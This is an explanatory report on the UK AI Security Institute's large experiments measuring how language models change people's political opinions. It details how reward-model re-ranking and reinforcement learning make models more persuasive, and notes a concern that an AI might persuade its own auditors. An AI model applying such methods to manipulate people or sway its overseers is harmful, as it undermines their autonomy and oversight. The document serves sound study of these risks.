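# The UK AI Security Institute's large-scale experiments on AI persuasion

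## What the institute studied and why

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangers to the public. Since December 2024 it has also run experiments with the Oxford Internet Institute and researchers at several other universities, recruiting tens of thousands of British adults online to hold text conversations with AI systems. Most of these systems were instructed to change the person's opinion on a political question. In later experiments, some were instructed to get the person to sign a petition or give money to charity. The experiments aim to measure how much influence such systems can have and to find out where it comes from.

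### The institute and its interest in persuasion

The government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's central job is to test AI models "wherever they come from, open or closed", in the words of a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and to share the research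 with allied countries.

Kyle did not include persuasion among his examples, and the first experiments were already under way when he spoke. AISI explains its reasons for the research in *How do AI models persuade?*, a web article on the largest of the studies. AI systems can now produce detailed arguments instantly and hold discussions that feel tailored to the listener, so they could influence what people think and do. AISI concedes that there is little evidence so far of anyone using them to persuade people maliciously at scale, but argues that this may change and that safeguards should be based on knowledge of what makes a system persuasive rather than on speculation.

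The institute needs human subjects to measure how persuasive an AI model is. Most tests of a model put a fixed set of questions to it and mark the answers, but persuasion has no set of correct answers to mark against. An argument that looks strong on the page may not change anyone's mind. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) argued that the only reliable measure is the change in the attitudes of real and varied people who read what the model writes.

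### Language models and randomized experiments

The experiments used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model produces a reply by repeatedly calculating what text is likely to come next. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text. Researchers often express a model's scale as its effective compute, an estimate of the number of arithmetic operations used in this stage. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to shape the model's behaviour, such as training it on instructions paired with good answers so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text. Two versions of a model can therefore be the same size and behave quite differently.

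A prompt is the text that a model receives when it is in use. It changes the model's behaviour in that conversation without changing its parameters, so prompting requires almost no resources. For example, a researcher can turn an ordinary chatbot into an advocate for higher taxes by writing a paragraph of instructions that the user never sees. The difference between open and closed models also matters for policy. Anyone can download an open model and train it further, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and outsiders use it as a service.

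A randomized experiment can test whether a conversation changes minds. Chance decides who gets the persuasive conversation and who goes into a control group that does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a gap in their later opinions can be attributed to the persuasion. Asking people their opinion before and after a conversation is not enough, because answers drift when someone hears the same question twice, and people who choose to argue with a chatbot may differ from people who do not. Most of the AISI experiments record opinion as agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. If the persuaded group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points (pp). This average could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80.

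A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far off it might be by chance. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the data do not establish that there is a difference. Researchers preregister a study by filing its design and main planned analyses before they collect the data, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

### The earlier study of single messages

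The conversation experiments grew out of a simpler study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether larger language models write more persuasive short messages. Models tend to improve at many tasks as they get larger, and by 2024 industry leaders were warning that persuasion might improve with size too. Three of the six researchers, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and Helen Margetts, later worked on the AISI experiments, and the institute, under its old name, paid for part of the study. The researchers released a preprint in June 2024, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the final version in 2025.

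Hackenburg and colleagues took 22 open models from five families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and gave them all the same post-training on 10,000 general examples, so that differences in persuasiveness would reflect size rather than each developer's own post-training. They added two leading closed models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, including border restrictions, assisted suicide and the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. On average, 75% read an AI message, 5% read a message written by a human, and 20% read nothing. All then rated their agreement with the policy.

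Messages from a model of average size in the sample (37.9 billion parameters) moved readers 5.77 percentage points (pp) towards the model's side. Larger models were more persuasive, by 1.26 pp for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 pp for each tenfold increase in parameters. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, which is what the researchers mean by sharply diminishing returns. In direct comparisons, neither closed model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages either, although there were only ten of those, one per issue.

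A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, and more flexible curves did not fit the data any better. The preprint's forecast of an "imminent ceiling" therefore relies on a second finding. The team scored every message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side. Of all the features they examined, including length, readability and the share of moral or emotional words, only this "task completion" score reliably predicted persuasion. Small models often failed on these criteria, unlike large ones. Once the researchers adjusted for the score, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The closed models already had perfect scores, so by this explanation they had no room left to improve.

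The evidence that task completion explains the larger models' advantage is weaker than the rest of the experiment. The study randomly assigned messages to people, but it did not randomize which models wrote coherently, and the team had not preregistered this analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues asked readers to interpret the result cautiously. The PNAS version also softened the preprint's wording. It changed "barely" to "only slightly" in describing how much more persuasive the leading models were than far smaller ones, and it calls task completion a "potential mediator", where the preprint said it appeared to account for the larger models' advantage.

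The 200-word messages gave a model no chance to answer objections, and the researchers thought it plausible that larger models had persuasive abilities that such short texts did not bring out. They had also not trained any model for persuasion, so their estimates might be a lower bound. They suggested testing conversations of several turns, messages tailored to the reader, training aimed at persuasion, and better prompts. The experiments that began that December varied all of these.

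### Three risks, and the studies that followed

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* ("the Science study"), which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, is the first and largest of the new studies. Each of its research questions starts from a way persuasive AI could do harm.

The institute asked whether larger models are more persuasive, partly out of concern that AI persuasion could concentrate influence. If persuasiveness rises quickly with model size, whoever controls or can access the largest models gains an advantage in shaping opinion, and those actors are likely to be powerful already.

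Persuasive AI could also be dangerous if it became widely available. Developers have made models much better at mathematics and reasoning through targeted post-training, and the same might work for persuasion. Small open models, many of which will run on a laptop, could then become strong persuaders for people running networks of fake accounts or stirring up unrest in a rival country. The institute therefore studied how much targeted post-training can add. This matters for regulation because rules for a handful of large developers would help limit the concentration of persuasive power but do very little about the misuse of small open models.

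The last risk is that a model might persuade people by exploiting what it knows about them as individuals or by telling them falsehoods. Either could damage privacy, trust and public debate, even in a good cause. The researchers therefore asked which strategies make persuasion successful and checked the accuracy of the models' claims.

All of this work concerned opinions, which do not always change together with behaviour. The political-action study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), therefore examined how large the effects on behaviour are, whether they track the effects on attitudes, and whether they come about in the same way. The expert-human study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, on the reasoning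 that elections, lobbying and fundraising are contests in which each side's persuasiveness matters relative to the other's. It also raises a concern that the earlier work had left aside, that an AI system with its own aims might persuade the people whose job is to audit it.

| Study | Main question | Data collection | Participants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science study (Studies 1–3) | What makes conversational AI persuasive: scale, post-training or strategy? | 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025 | 76,977 (42,357 different people) | Preprint July 2025; *Science*, 4 December 2025 |
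| Political-action study (two studies) | Can AI get people to act, and do effects on opinion predict effects on action? | 18–23 September 2025; 5–17 March 2026 | 14,779 people, 17,950 responses | Preprint, April 2026 |
| Expert-human study (four studies) | Can AI out-persuade skilled, well-paid humans, and why? | 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026; follow-up September 2026 | 6,923 persuadees (the people being persuaded), 18,978 conversations | Preprint June 2026, revised November 2026 |

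The Science study's total of 76,977 participants is the sum of its three experiments, and it counts many people more than once because they took part in more than one. In the expert-human study, people could return to discuss a different issue, so there were many more conversations than participants. In a talk at Cambridge, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, Hackenburg (2026) described a multi-year programme with over 100,000 participants, a total that may also count some people more than once.

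Researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics and Stanford worked with AISI on all three studies, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was a partner in the first. The government paid for much of the work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funded the *Science* study (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*), and AISI supported the expert-human study. Hackenburg, Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Christopher Summerfield are authors of all three studies, and each study recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be. Only the *Science* study has so far appeared in a journal.

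## Does a larger model persuade better?

Larger models persuade better when the rest of their training is the same. In the *Science* study, a tenfold increase in the computation used to pre-train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in its persuasive effect. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, however, the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness. A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was more persuasive than an older one by about as much as the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expect future gains in persuasiveness to come more from post-training than from scale. That forecast is probably right for the kinds of model they tested, but it is less well supported than the measurements.

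Some earlier comparisons could not separate the effect of model size from that of post-training. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which arguments by newer models such as Claude 3 changed opinions nearly as much as human arguments did, while the smaller Claude Instant 1.2 had significantly less impact. In another, ChatGPT wrote more effective political messages for particular kinds of voter than its predecessor GPT-3 did. Companies usually change both size and post-training from one model to the next, so these comparisons cannot show which change made the newer models more persuasive.

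### Effective compute

The number of parameters shows how large a model is, but not how much training it had. The *Science* study therefore measures scale by effective compute, the operations used in pre-training. Where a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, a standard approximation gives the figure:

effective compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires. Predicting the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

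The smallest model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Its effective compute is 6 × (5 × 10⁸) × (2.4 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. Meta's Llama3-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its effective compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 5,000 times as much, or 3.7 orders of magnitude.

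Ranking models by effective compute can give a different order from ranking them by parameter count. Llama3-8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B but about twice the effective compute, because it was trained on nearly four times as many tokens.

OpenAI and xAI do not publish the training compute of their leading models, so the figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the scale of AI models, estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for GPT-4o and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten to get 2.1 × 10²⁶, because industry insiders had put GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at about ten times that of GPT-4. Their supplement also gives a second estimate for GPT-4o of about 1.5 × 10²⁶, four times the first, which assumes the model has 1.7 trillion parameters.

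### Two groups of models

The researchers measured the effect of scale across 17 models that had no training aimed at persuasion, and split the models into two groups.

Ten of the models were open, seven from the Qwen1.5 family and three from the Llama family. The team gave each of these the same chat training on 100,000 conversations from the public dataset Ultrachat, after removing refusals and phrases such as "As an AI language model". Because the post-training was identical, differences in persuasiveness within this group should mostly reflect scale, though they may also reflect differences in the pre-training data that Alibaba and Meta used.

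The other seven models came with their developers' own post-training: two chat versions of Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o from August 2024, GPT-4o from March 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. These include the most capable models available at the time, but their developers post-trained them with different and mostly undisclosed methods. If a very large model persuades poorly, its size may have given it little advantage, or its developer may have trained it in a way that made it less persuasive.

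Chance decided which model a participant talked to. The table gives the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues report for 12 of the models.

| Model | Post-training | Effective compute | Persuasive effect in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Same chat training | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.24 (−0.02 to 2.51) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Same chat training | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.44 (4.45 to 6.42) |
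| Llama3-8B | Same chat training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.24 (4.20 to 6.29) |
| Qwen1.5-32B | Same chat training | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.35 (6.28 to 8.42) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Same chat training | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.26 (5.13 to 7.38) |
| Llama3-70B | Same chat training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.95 (6.80 to 9.10) |
| Llama3-405B | Same chat training | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.70 (8.09 to 9.31) |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | Developer's own | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.68 (7.57 to 9.78) |
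| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Developer's own | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 (7.83 to 9.42) |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Developer's own | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 (10.92 to 12.61) |
| GPT-4.5 | Developer's own | about 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 (9.66 to 11.36) |
| Grok-3 | Developer's own | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 (7.92 to 10.18) |

In the first seven rows, the persuasive effect clearly rises with scale, but not smoothly. Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B have almost the same effective compute and had the same chat training, yet their effects differ by about two points.

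### The scaling curve

To measure the rise, the researchers used a Bayesian meta-regression. They first estimated each model's persuasive effect in each of the three experiments, which gave 22 estimates because some models appeared more than once. They then fitted a line relating these estimates to the logarithm of effective compute, giving more weight to the more precise estimates and allowing each experiment its own baseline. Because the analysis is Bayesian, if its assumptions hold, the true slope has a 95% probability of lying within the reported interval.

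For all the models together, with the baseline of the first experiment, the fitted line is:

persuasive effect = 1.39 + 1.59 × log₁₀(effective compute ÷ 10²¹)

On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), so returns diminish as compute grows, as they did with the single messages. For Llama3-405B, the logarithm of compute is 4.56 and the line gives 8.6 pp, very close to the measured 8.70. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, the logarithm is 0.86 and the line gives 2.8 pp, more than twice the measured 1.24.

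The researchers preregistered this overall analysis but not the separate analyses they ran for each group. The slope was 1.83 pp per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25) for the models with identical chat training and 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) for the developers' models.

The second interval is too wide to show that scale no longer helps. It includes a loss of more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in compute, and its upper end just reaches the slope of the uniformly trained group. A direct test found that the two slopes differ by 1.39 percentage points, but the interval for that difference (0.11 to 2.72) barely excludes zero. The lower slope is based on only seven models, and the compute figures for five of them are estimates.

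Scale only weakly predicted how these models ranked in persuasiveness. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o each moved opinion by 8.45 pp, although GPT-4o has about 15 times the estimated compute. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was significantly more persuasive than both GPT-4.5, which has more than 5 times its estimated compute, and Grok-3, which has about 12 times.

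The slope among the open models could also be distorted if people gave up on the weakest models or if the sample was unrepresentative. Of those assigned to Qwen1.5-0.5B, 10.6% never gave a final opinion, compared with 3.1% of the control group. If the people who left were the least persuaded, the remaining answers would make the small model look more persuasive than it was, and the slope would be too shallow. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, the overall slope was almost unchanged at 1.58 pp. Reweighting the sample to match the UK census by age, sex and education gave essentially the same result.

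The larger models may also have been more persuasive simply because they were more coherent. In the earlier experiment with single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues found that staying legible and on topic could account for the larger models' advantage. The regressions in the *Science* study do not adjust for coherence, so it may explain some of the rise in persuasion from the very smallest models. It is a less plausible explanation for the rise from 5.44 pp for Qwen1.5-7B to 8.70 pp for Llama3-405B, since a 7-billion-parameter model can usually hold a coherent conversation.

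### Why the researchers kept a straight line

A forecast from the scaling curve depends on the curve's shape. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a straight line with a flexible curve (a generalized additive model) that can bend to follow the data. They removed one estimate at a time, fitted both models to the rest, and scored how well each predicted the missing one. They would keep the straight line unless the flexible curve predicted significantly better.

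For all models together, the line scored 0.51 better than the curve (standard error 2.54), effectively a tie. The line scored 1.21 better for the developers' models (standard error 0.46), while the curve scored 2.48 better for the uniformly trained models (standard error 1.33). Because the curve's lead was slightly less than two standard errors, the researchers did not count it as significant and kept the line.

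The straight line was therefore partly a default choice, and the group with the cleanest evidence on scale somewhat favours a curve. The three Llama models suggest that the curve might flatten as models get larger. Moving from Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B, which used about nine times the compute, added 2.7 pp. Moving from Llama3-70B to Llama3-405B, which used nearly six times the compute, added 0.75 pp, about half of what the 1.83 slope implies. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the estimate for the middle one could be off by more than a percentage point. But if returns do flatten near the top, a straight line overstates what still larger models would gain, and the case for post-training becomes stronger.

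### The forecast and the two versions of GPT-4o

The forecast adds 1.59 percentage points (pp) of persuasive effect for each tenfold increase in compute, so a hundredfold increase adds 3.19 pp (calculated from the unrounded figure). The frontier models of the time, the most capable ones, had a persuasive effect of 10.6 pp. A model with ten times their compute would therefore reach about 12.2 pp, and one with a hundred times about 13.8 pp.

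Hackenburg and colleagues compare this with the difference between two versions of GPT-4o in the third experiment. The March 2025 version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version (2.91 to 4.09). They treat the two as equal in scale and different only in post-training, so they conclude that one developer's changes to post-training increased persuasiveness by more than multiplying compute by a hundred would.

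The margin in that comparison depends on which conversations are counted. The 3.50 pp figure averages over every conversation with the two models in the third experiment, including those in which a reward model, a second model trained to predict persuasiveness, chose the replies. The scaling curve excludes such conversations. When the researchers compared the two models without the reward model, the gap was 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99), slightly below the 3.19 pp forecast.

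The forecast is also uncertain. Doubling the ends of the slope's interval gives a gain of 2.1 to 4.3 pp from a hundredfold increase in compute, and the steeper slope of the uniformly trained models gives 3.7 pp. The data therefore do not show that the newer GPT-4o gained more than a hundredfold increase would bring. They do support the claim that it gained more than a tenfold increase would bring, because the low end of the like-for-like gap, 2.32 pp, is above the high end of the tenfold forecast, 2.13 pp.

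### Does scale really matter less?

The researchers' conclusion depends on the two versions of GPT-4o differing only in post-training. OpenAI has not published how much compute went into either, and the researchers used the same outside estimate for both. If the model received more pre-training between August and March, part of the gap in persuasiveness would be due to scale. The researchers also compared the largest gain they saw from developers' post-training with the average gain expected from scale. A typical post-training update may do much less, and some may make a model less persuasive.

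A second comparison in the table does not require guessing how much compute was used. Qwen1.5-72B and Qwen1.5-72B-chat have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same 3 trillion tokens. The model moved opinion by 6.26 pp with the team's chat training and by 8.68 pp with Alibaba's own post-training. On the scaling curves, that 2.4 pp gap corresponds to 20 to 35 times the compute. The comparison between the GPT-4o versions shows a gap in the same direction. However, the Qwen comparison is between light chat training and a company's full post-training, and a company that already post-trains its models thoroughly has less to gain.

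Uncertain compute figures weaken the results for the developers' models more than those for the open ones. The study's other figure for GPT-4o implies four times the compute listed in the main table. If that is right, GPT-4o belongs 0.6 of a tenfold step further along the curve, where the line predicts nearly one point more persuasion. An error of that size in one or two of the seven models could noticeably change their slope of 0.32. It would have little effect on the slope of 1.83 for the uniformly trained models, whose sizes are public.

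The forecast also reaches well beyond the data. A hundredfold increase from Grok-3 means about 4.6 × 10²⁸ operations, over a thousand times the compute of Llama3-405B, the largest model in the study with published figures. The trend could weaken before then because, as the researchers point out, there may be limits to how far people can be persuaded, and developers may not be able to keep increasing compute at the same rate. Recent models may already have been gaining less from scale than earlier ones did, but the researchers allow that new model designs could raise the returns again.

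Scale and post-training are also harder to separate than the comparison implies. Effective compute counts only pre-training, so a developer could use more computation in post-training and make a model more persuasive without increasing its effective compute. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that powerful organizations with exclusive post-training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. Even if scale adds little persuasiveness, persuasive power could therefore still become concentrated through post-training.

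The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released considerably more capable ones, so the forecast's "current frontier" and its starting point of 10.6 pp are out of date. If a leading company's new model were more persuasive, that would not show that scale was the cause, because the developer would almost certainly have changed the post-training too. A better test would repeat the uniform chat training on newer and larger open models, which would extend the range of sizes over which the effect of scale can be isolated. Isolating it in the leading companies' models would require a developer to post-train two sizes of model in the same way and let outside researchers compare them.

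## Training a model to persuade

OpenAI has not said what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. In Study 2 of the *Science* study, which ran from 7 March to 10 April 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues did their own post-training specifically to make models more persuasive. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate successful conversations, made almost no difference. A reward model, which scores several possible replies so that the system can send the best one, added 2.32 pp to the persuasive effect of two open models. It added only about 0.63 pp to models that companies had already post-trained.

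### Imitating successful conversations

Both methods reuse the conversations from Study 1, in which people gave their opinion before and after talking with a model. For fine-tuning, the researchers selected the most persuasive of these conversations. They first discarded those of six weaker models, whose average effect was smaller than that of a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. To avoid favouring people who were easy to move, they then fitted a statistical model that predicted each person's final opinion from their first one, the issue, how much they cared about it, and traits such as age, party and political knowledge. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended furthest above the prediction. For example, if someone starts at 40, is predicted to end at 48, and ends at 63, the conversation scores 15.

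This gave the researchers 10,302 conversations. They trained the model on 9,270 and kept the other 1,032 for testing. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce replies like those in the examples.

The score is a noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was, because a person's final answer also depends on how they use the scale and on traits the survey did not ask about. The top quarter must therefore include some ordinary arguments that happened to reach a receptive person. A model trained only on successful conversations also gets no examples of arguments that failed.

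### Choosing among candidate replies

The reward model is a second language model, which never writes to the participant. The team made it by fine-tuning GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service, on 56,283 conversations from Study 1, this time including the unsuccessful ones. They cut each conversation off at every turn and trained the model to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the participant's next message, to keep it from fitting quirks of the training data.

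During a live conversation, the persuading model writes 12 candidate replies to each message (20 in Study 3). The reward model scores them all, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score. This is called re-ranking. In an invented example, a model has instructions to argue for free bus travel for everyone under 25, and the participant has just objected that the scheme would cost too much. With three candidates instead of 12, the turn might look like this:

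| Candidate reply | Predicted change of opinion by the end |
|---|---|
| Agrees that cost matters and asks what the participant would cut to pay for the scheme | 3.1 pp |
| Compares the cost with what the council already spends on roads and parking | 6.4 pp |
| Describes an apprentice who turned down a job because she could not afford the fare | 4.9 pp |

The system sends the reply about council spending and discards the other two. The participant answers, the persuading model writes new candidates, and the scoring starts again. Persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average, so with 12 candidates per turn, the persuading model writes about 84 replies to send seven.

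None of this changes the persuading model's parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues count the method as post-training, but the model writes the same kinds of reply as before and only the selection improves. The gain therefore depends on how much the candidates differ and how well the reward model can tell them apart. If persuasiveness varies among the candidates along a bell curve, a standard result about the largest of several random draws gives the expected gain from one choice:

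gain = r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness, r is the correlation between that persuasiveness and the reward model's scores, and m depends only on the number of candidates. The value of m is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and about 1.87 for 20, so going from 12 to 20 increases the gain by only about 15%. If the candidates are nearly identical, s is close to zero and writing more hardly helps.

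### Two methods on two open models

The team tried both methods on Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.1-405B, after giving them the same general chat training as the other open models. Each model had four versions: one with no persuasion training, one with fine-tuning, one with the reward model, and one with both. In the combined version, the fine-tuned model wrote the candidate replies. The team randomly assigned participants to the versions.

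This two-by-two design uses participants efficiently because everyone contributes to the estimates for both methods. Half of the roughly 19,300 people in this part of the study talked to a system with the reward model and half to one without, and fine-tuning was split the same way. The design can also show whether the methods interact, meaning that their combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The table gives each version's persuasive effect in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

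| Version | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.93 (5.08 to 6.79) | 7.64 (6.93 to 8.35) |
| Fine-tuning | 6.72 (5.87 to 7.56) | 7.81 (7.10 to 8.52) |
| Reward model | 8.97 (8.06 to 9.88) | 9.76 (9.04 to 10.49) |
| Both | 9.07 (8.19 to 9.96) | 9.93 (9.20 to 10.66) |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 pp (1.89 to 2.75) to a baseline of 7.3 pp, an increase of about a third. It also made the models' claims slightly less accurate. Fine-tuning added 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not statistically significant. The reward model's effect did not differ significantly when the model that wrote the candidates had been fine-tuned.

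The fine-tuning comparison has a small flaw. According to the supplement's design outline, the researchers wrote prompts for eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or presenting facts, and randomly assigned them only to the versions without fine-tuning. In Study 2, those strategies averaged about half a point better than a bare instruction to be persuasive. If the fine-tuned models had only the bare instruction, the study understates the effect of fine-tuning by roughly that much. Even with that correction, the effect would be well under half that of the reward model.

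The study's headline figure is that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues do not say which comparison this comes from, but it matches the supplement's estimates for Llama3.1-8B, which are 8.97 percentage points with the reward model and 5.93 without it (8.97 ÷ 5.93 = 1.51). The same calculation gives 28% for Llama3.1-405B. The 51% is therefore the increase for the model that was least persuasive to begin with, and it amounts to 3.0 percentage points.

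That gain raised the small model's effect from about 6 pp to 9 pp. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as equal to or better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's effect in the same experiment was 8.55 pp (7.30 to 9.79), so "equal" is the safer description. With the reward model, the small model also had a larger estimated effect than Llama3.1-405B without it, despite having about one-fiftieth of the effective compute. But the August 2024 GPT-4o was a fairly weak standard of comparison, since the much older GPT-3.5 was about as persuasive.

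A later experiment by another team found that fine-tuning made a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 American adults read texts on ten divisive issues, some written by Llama-3.1-8B at successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the previous stage, when the model had trained on conspiracy texts. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added almost nothing (0.03).

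The two results are hard to compare. A model just trained on conspiracy texts may benefit more from good examples than one with ordinary chat training. Dalmiere and colleagues also tested texts rather than conversations. They found that GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, whereas a single message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 pp in Study 1. Their experiment may have been too small to detect effects that the larger studies find easily, or its texts may have been too weak to produce them.

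### Models that companies had already trained

The researchers also added the reward model to the developers' models, which they did not fine-tune because many are closed. The table shows the persuasive effect in percentage points with and without the reward model.

| Model | Study | Without | With | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
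| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |

On average, the reward model changed the effect by −0.08 pp in Study 2 (−1.05 to 0.88) and +0.80 pp in Study 3 (0.33 to 1.26). Study 2's interval contains Study 3's estimate, so the two studies do not conflict. Study 3 measured the difference more precisely because it had about 17,800 people, against 4,050 in Study 2. The average weighted by precision is +0.63 pp, on a baseline of 9.8 pp. This is statistically significant, but only about a quarter of the gain for the Llama models.

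Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that companies' post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which gives the reward model less to choose between (a smaller s in the formula above). They did not test this experimentally. This explanation fits the pattern in Study 3 better than the idea that people were approaching a limit on how far they could be persuaded. If they had been, the most persuasive models should have gained least, but GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o gained most. The differences between individual models are imprecise, however.

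Some of the reward model's gain may also have come from improvements that a company's post-training normally provides. The Llama models had only the team's light chat training, so they probably produced more weak or rambling replies, which picking the best of 12 filters out. In Study 1, Alibaba's own post-training made Qwen1.5-72B 2.4 pp more persuasive than the team's chat training did, almost exactly as much as the reward model added to the Llama models. The researchers did not test the reward model on an open model with its company's full post-training, which is probably what someone building a persuasive system would download first. The gain there might be closer to 0.63 pp than to 2.32 pp.

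### Whether better training would add more

Hackenburg and colleagues call their result for the reward model a likely lower bound. All 12 candidates came from the same prompt, so the reward model could only select the best reply within a single strategy. In the bus example, a model instructed to tell stories would have written three stories. Letting the reward model select among strategies too would give it more varied candidates, which the researchers expect to work better.

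They are probably right about that, but the test also favoured the reward model, because the 697 issues in Studies 2 and 3 were among the 707 in its training data. It may have learned which arguments work on particular issues as well as what makes a reply persuasive in general, so the gain on an unfamiliar issue could be smaller. This matters less for misuse than for the general claim, because a campaign trying to change minds on a single question could collect data on that question.

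Besides choosing among replies, a developer could use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's own parameters towards replies that earn high scores. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built artificial training environments from existing records of people persuading each other, and report that even small models became significantly more persuasive in them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training against a simulated persuadee, the language model Qwen3-14B. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best model given only a prompt. Such methods would remove most of the need for human participants if the gains carried over to people, but success against a simulated persuadee is weak evidence that they would, because a persuader can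 learn to exploit habits of the other model that people do not share.

### What a small actor would need

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even actors with limited computing power could train highly persuasive systems and so avoid the safeguards that companies build into their models. The experiment supports part of this conclusion, since a small open model became about as persuasive as a well-known commercial one without being retrained.

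But the small model relied on GPT-4o, a far larger closed model, to choose every reply it sent. Someone who copied the setup exactly would depend on OpenAI for each reply, and OpenAI could refuse the work or cut off the account. To avoid a company's safeguards, they would need an open reward model, and the study does not show how well one would perform.

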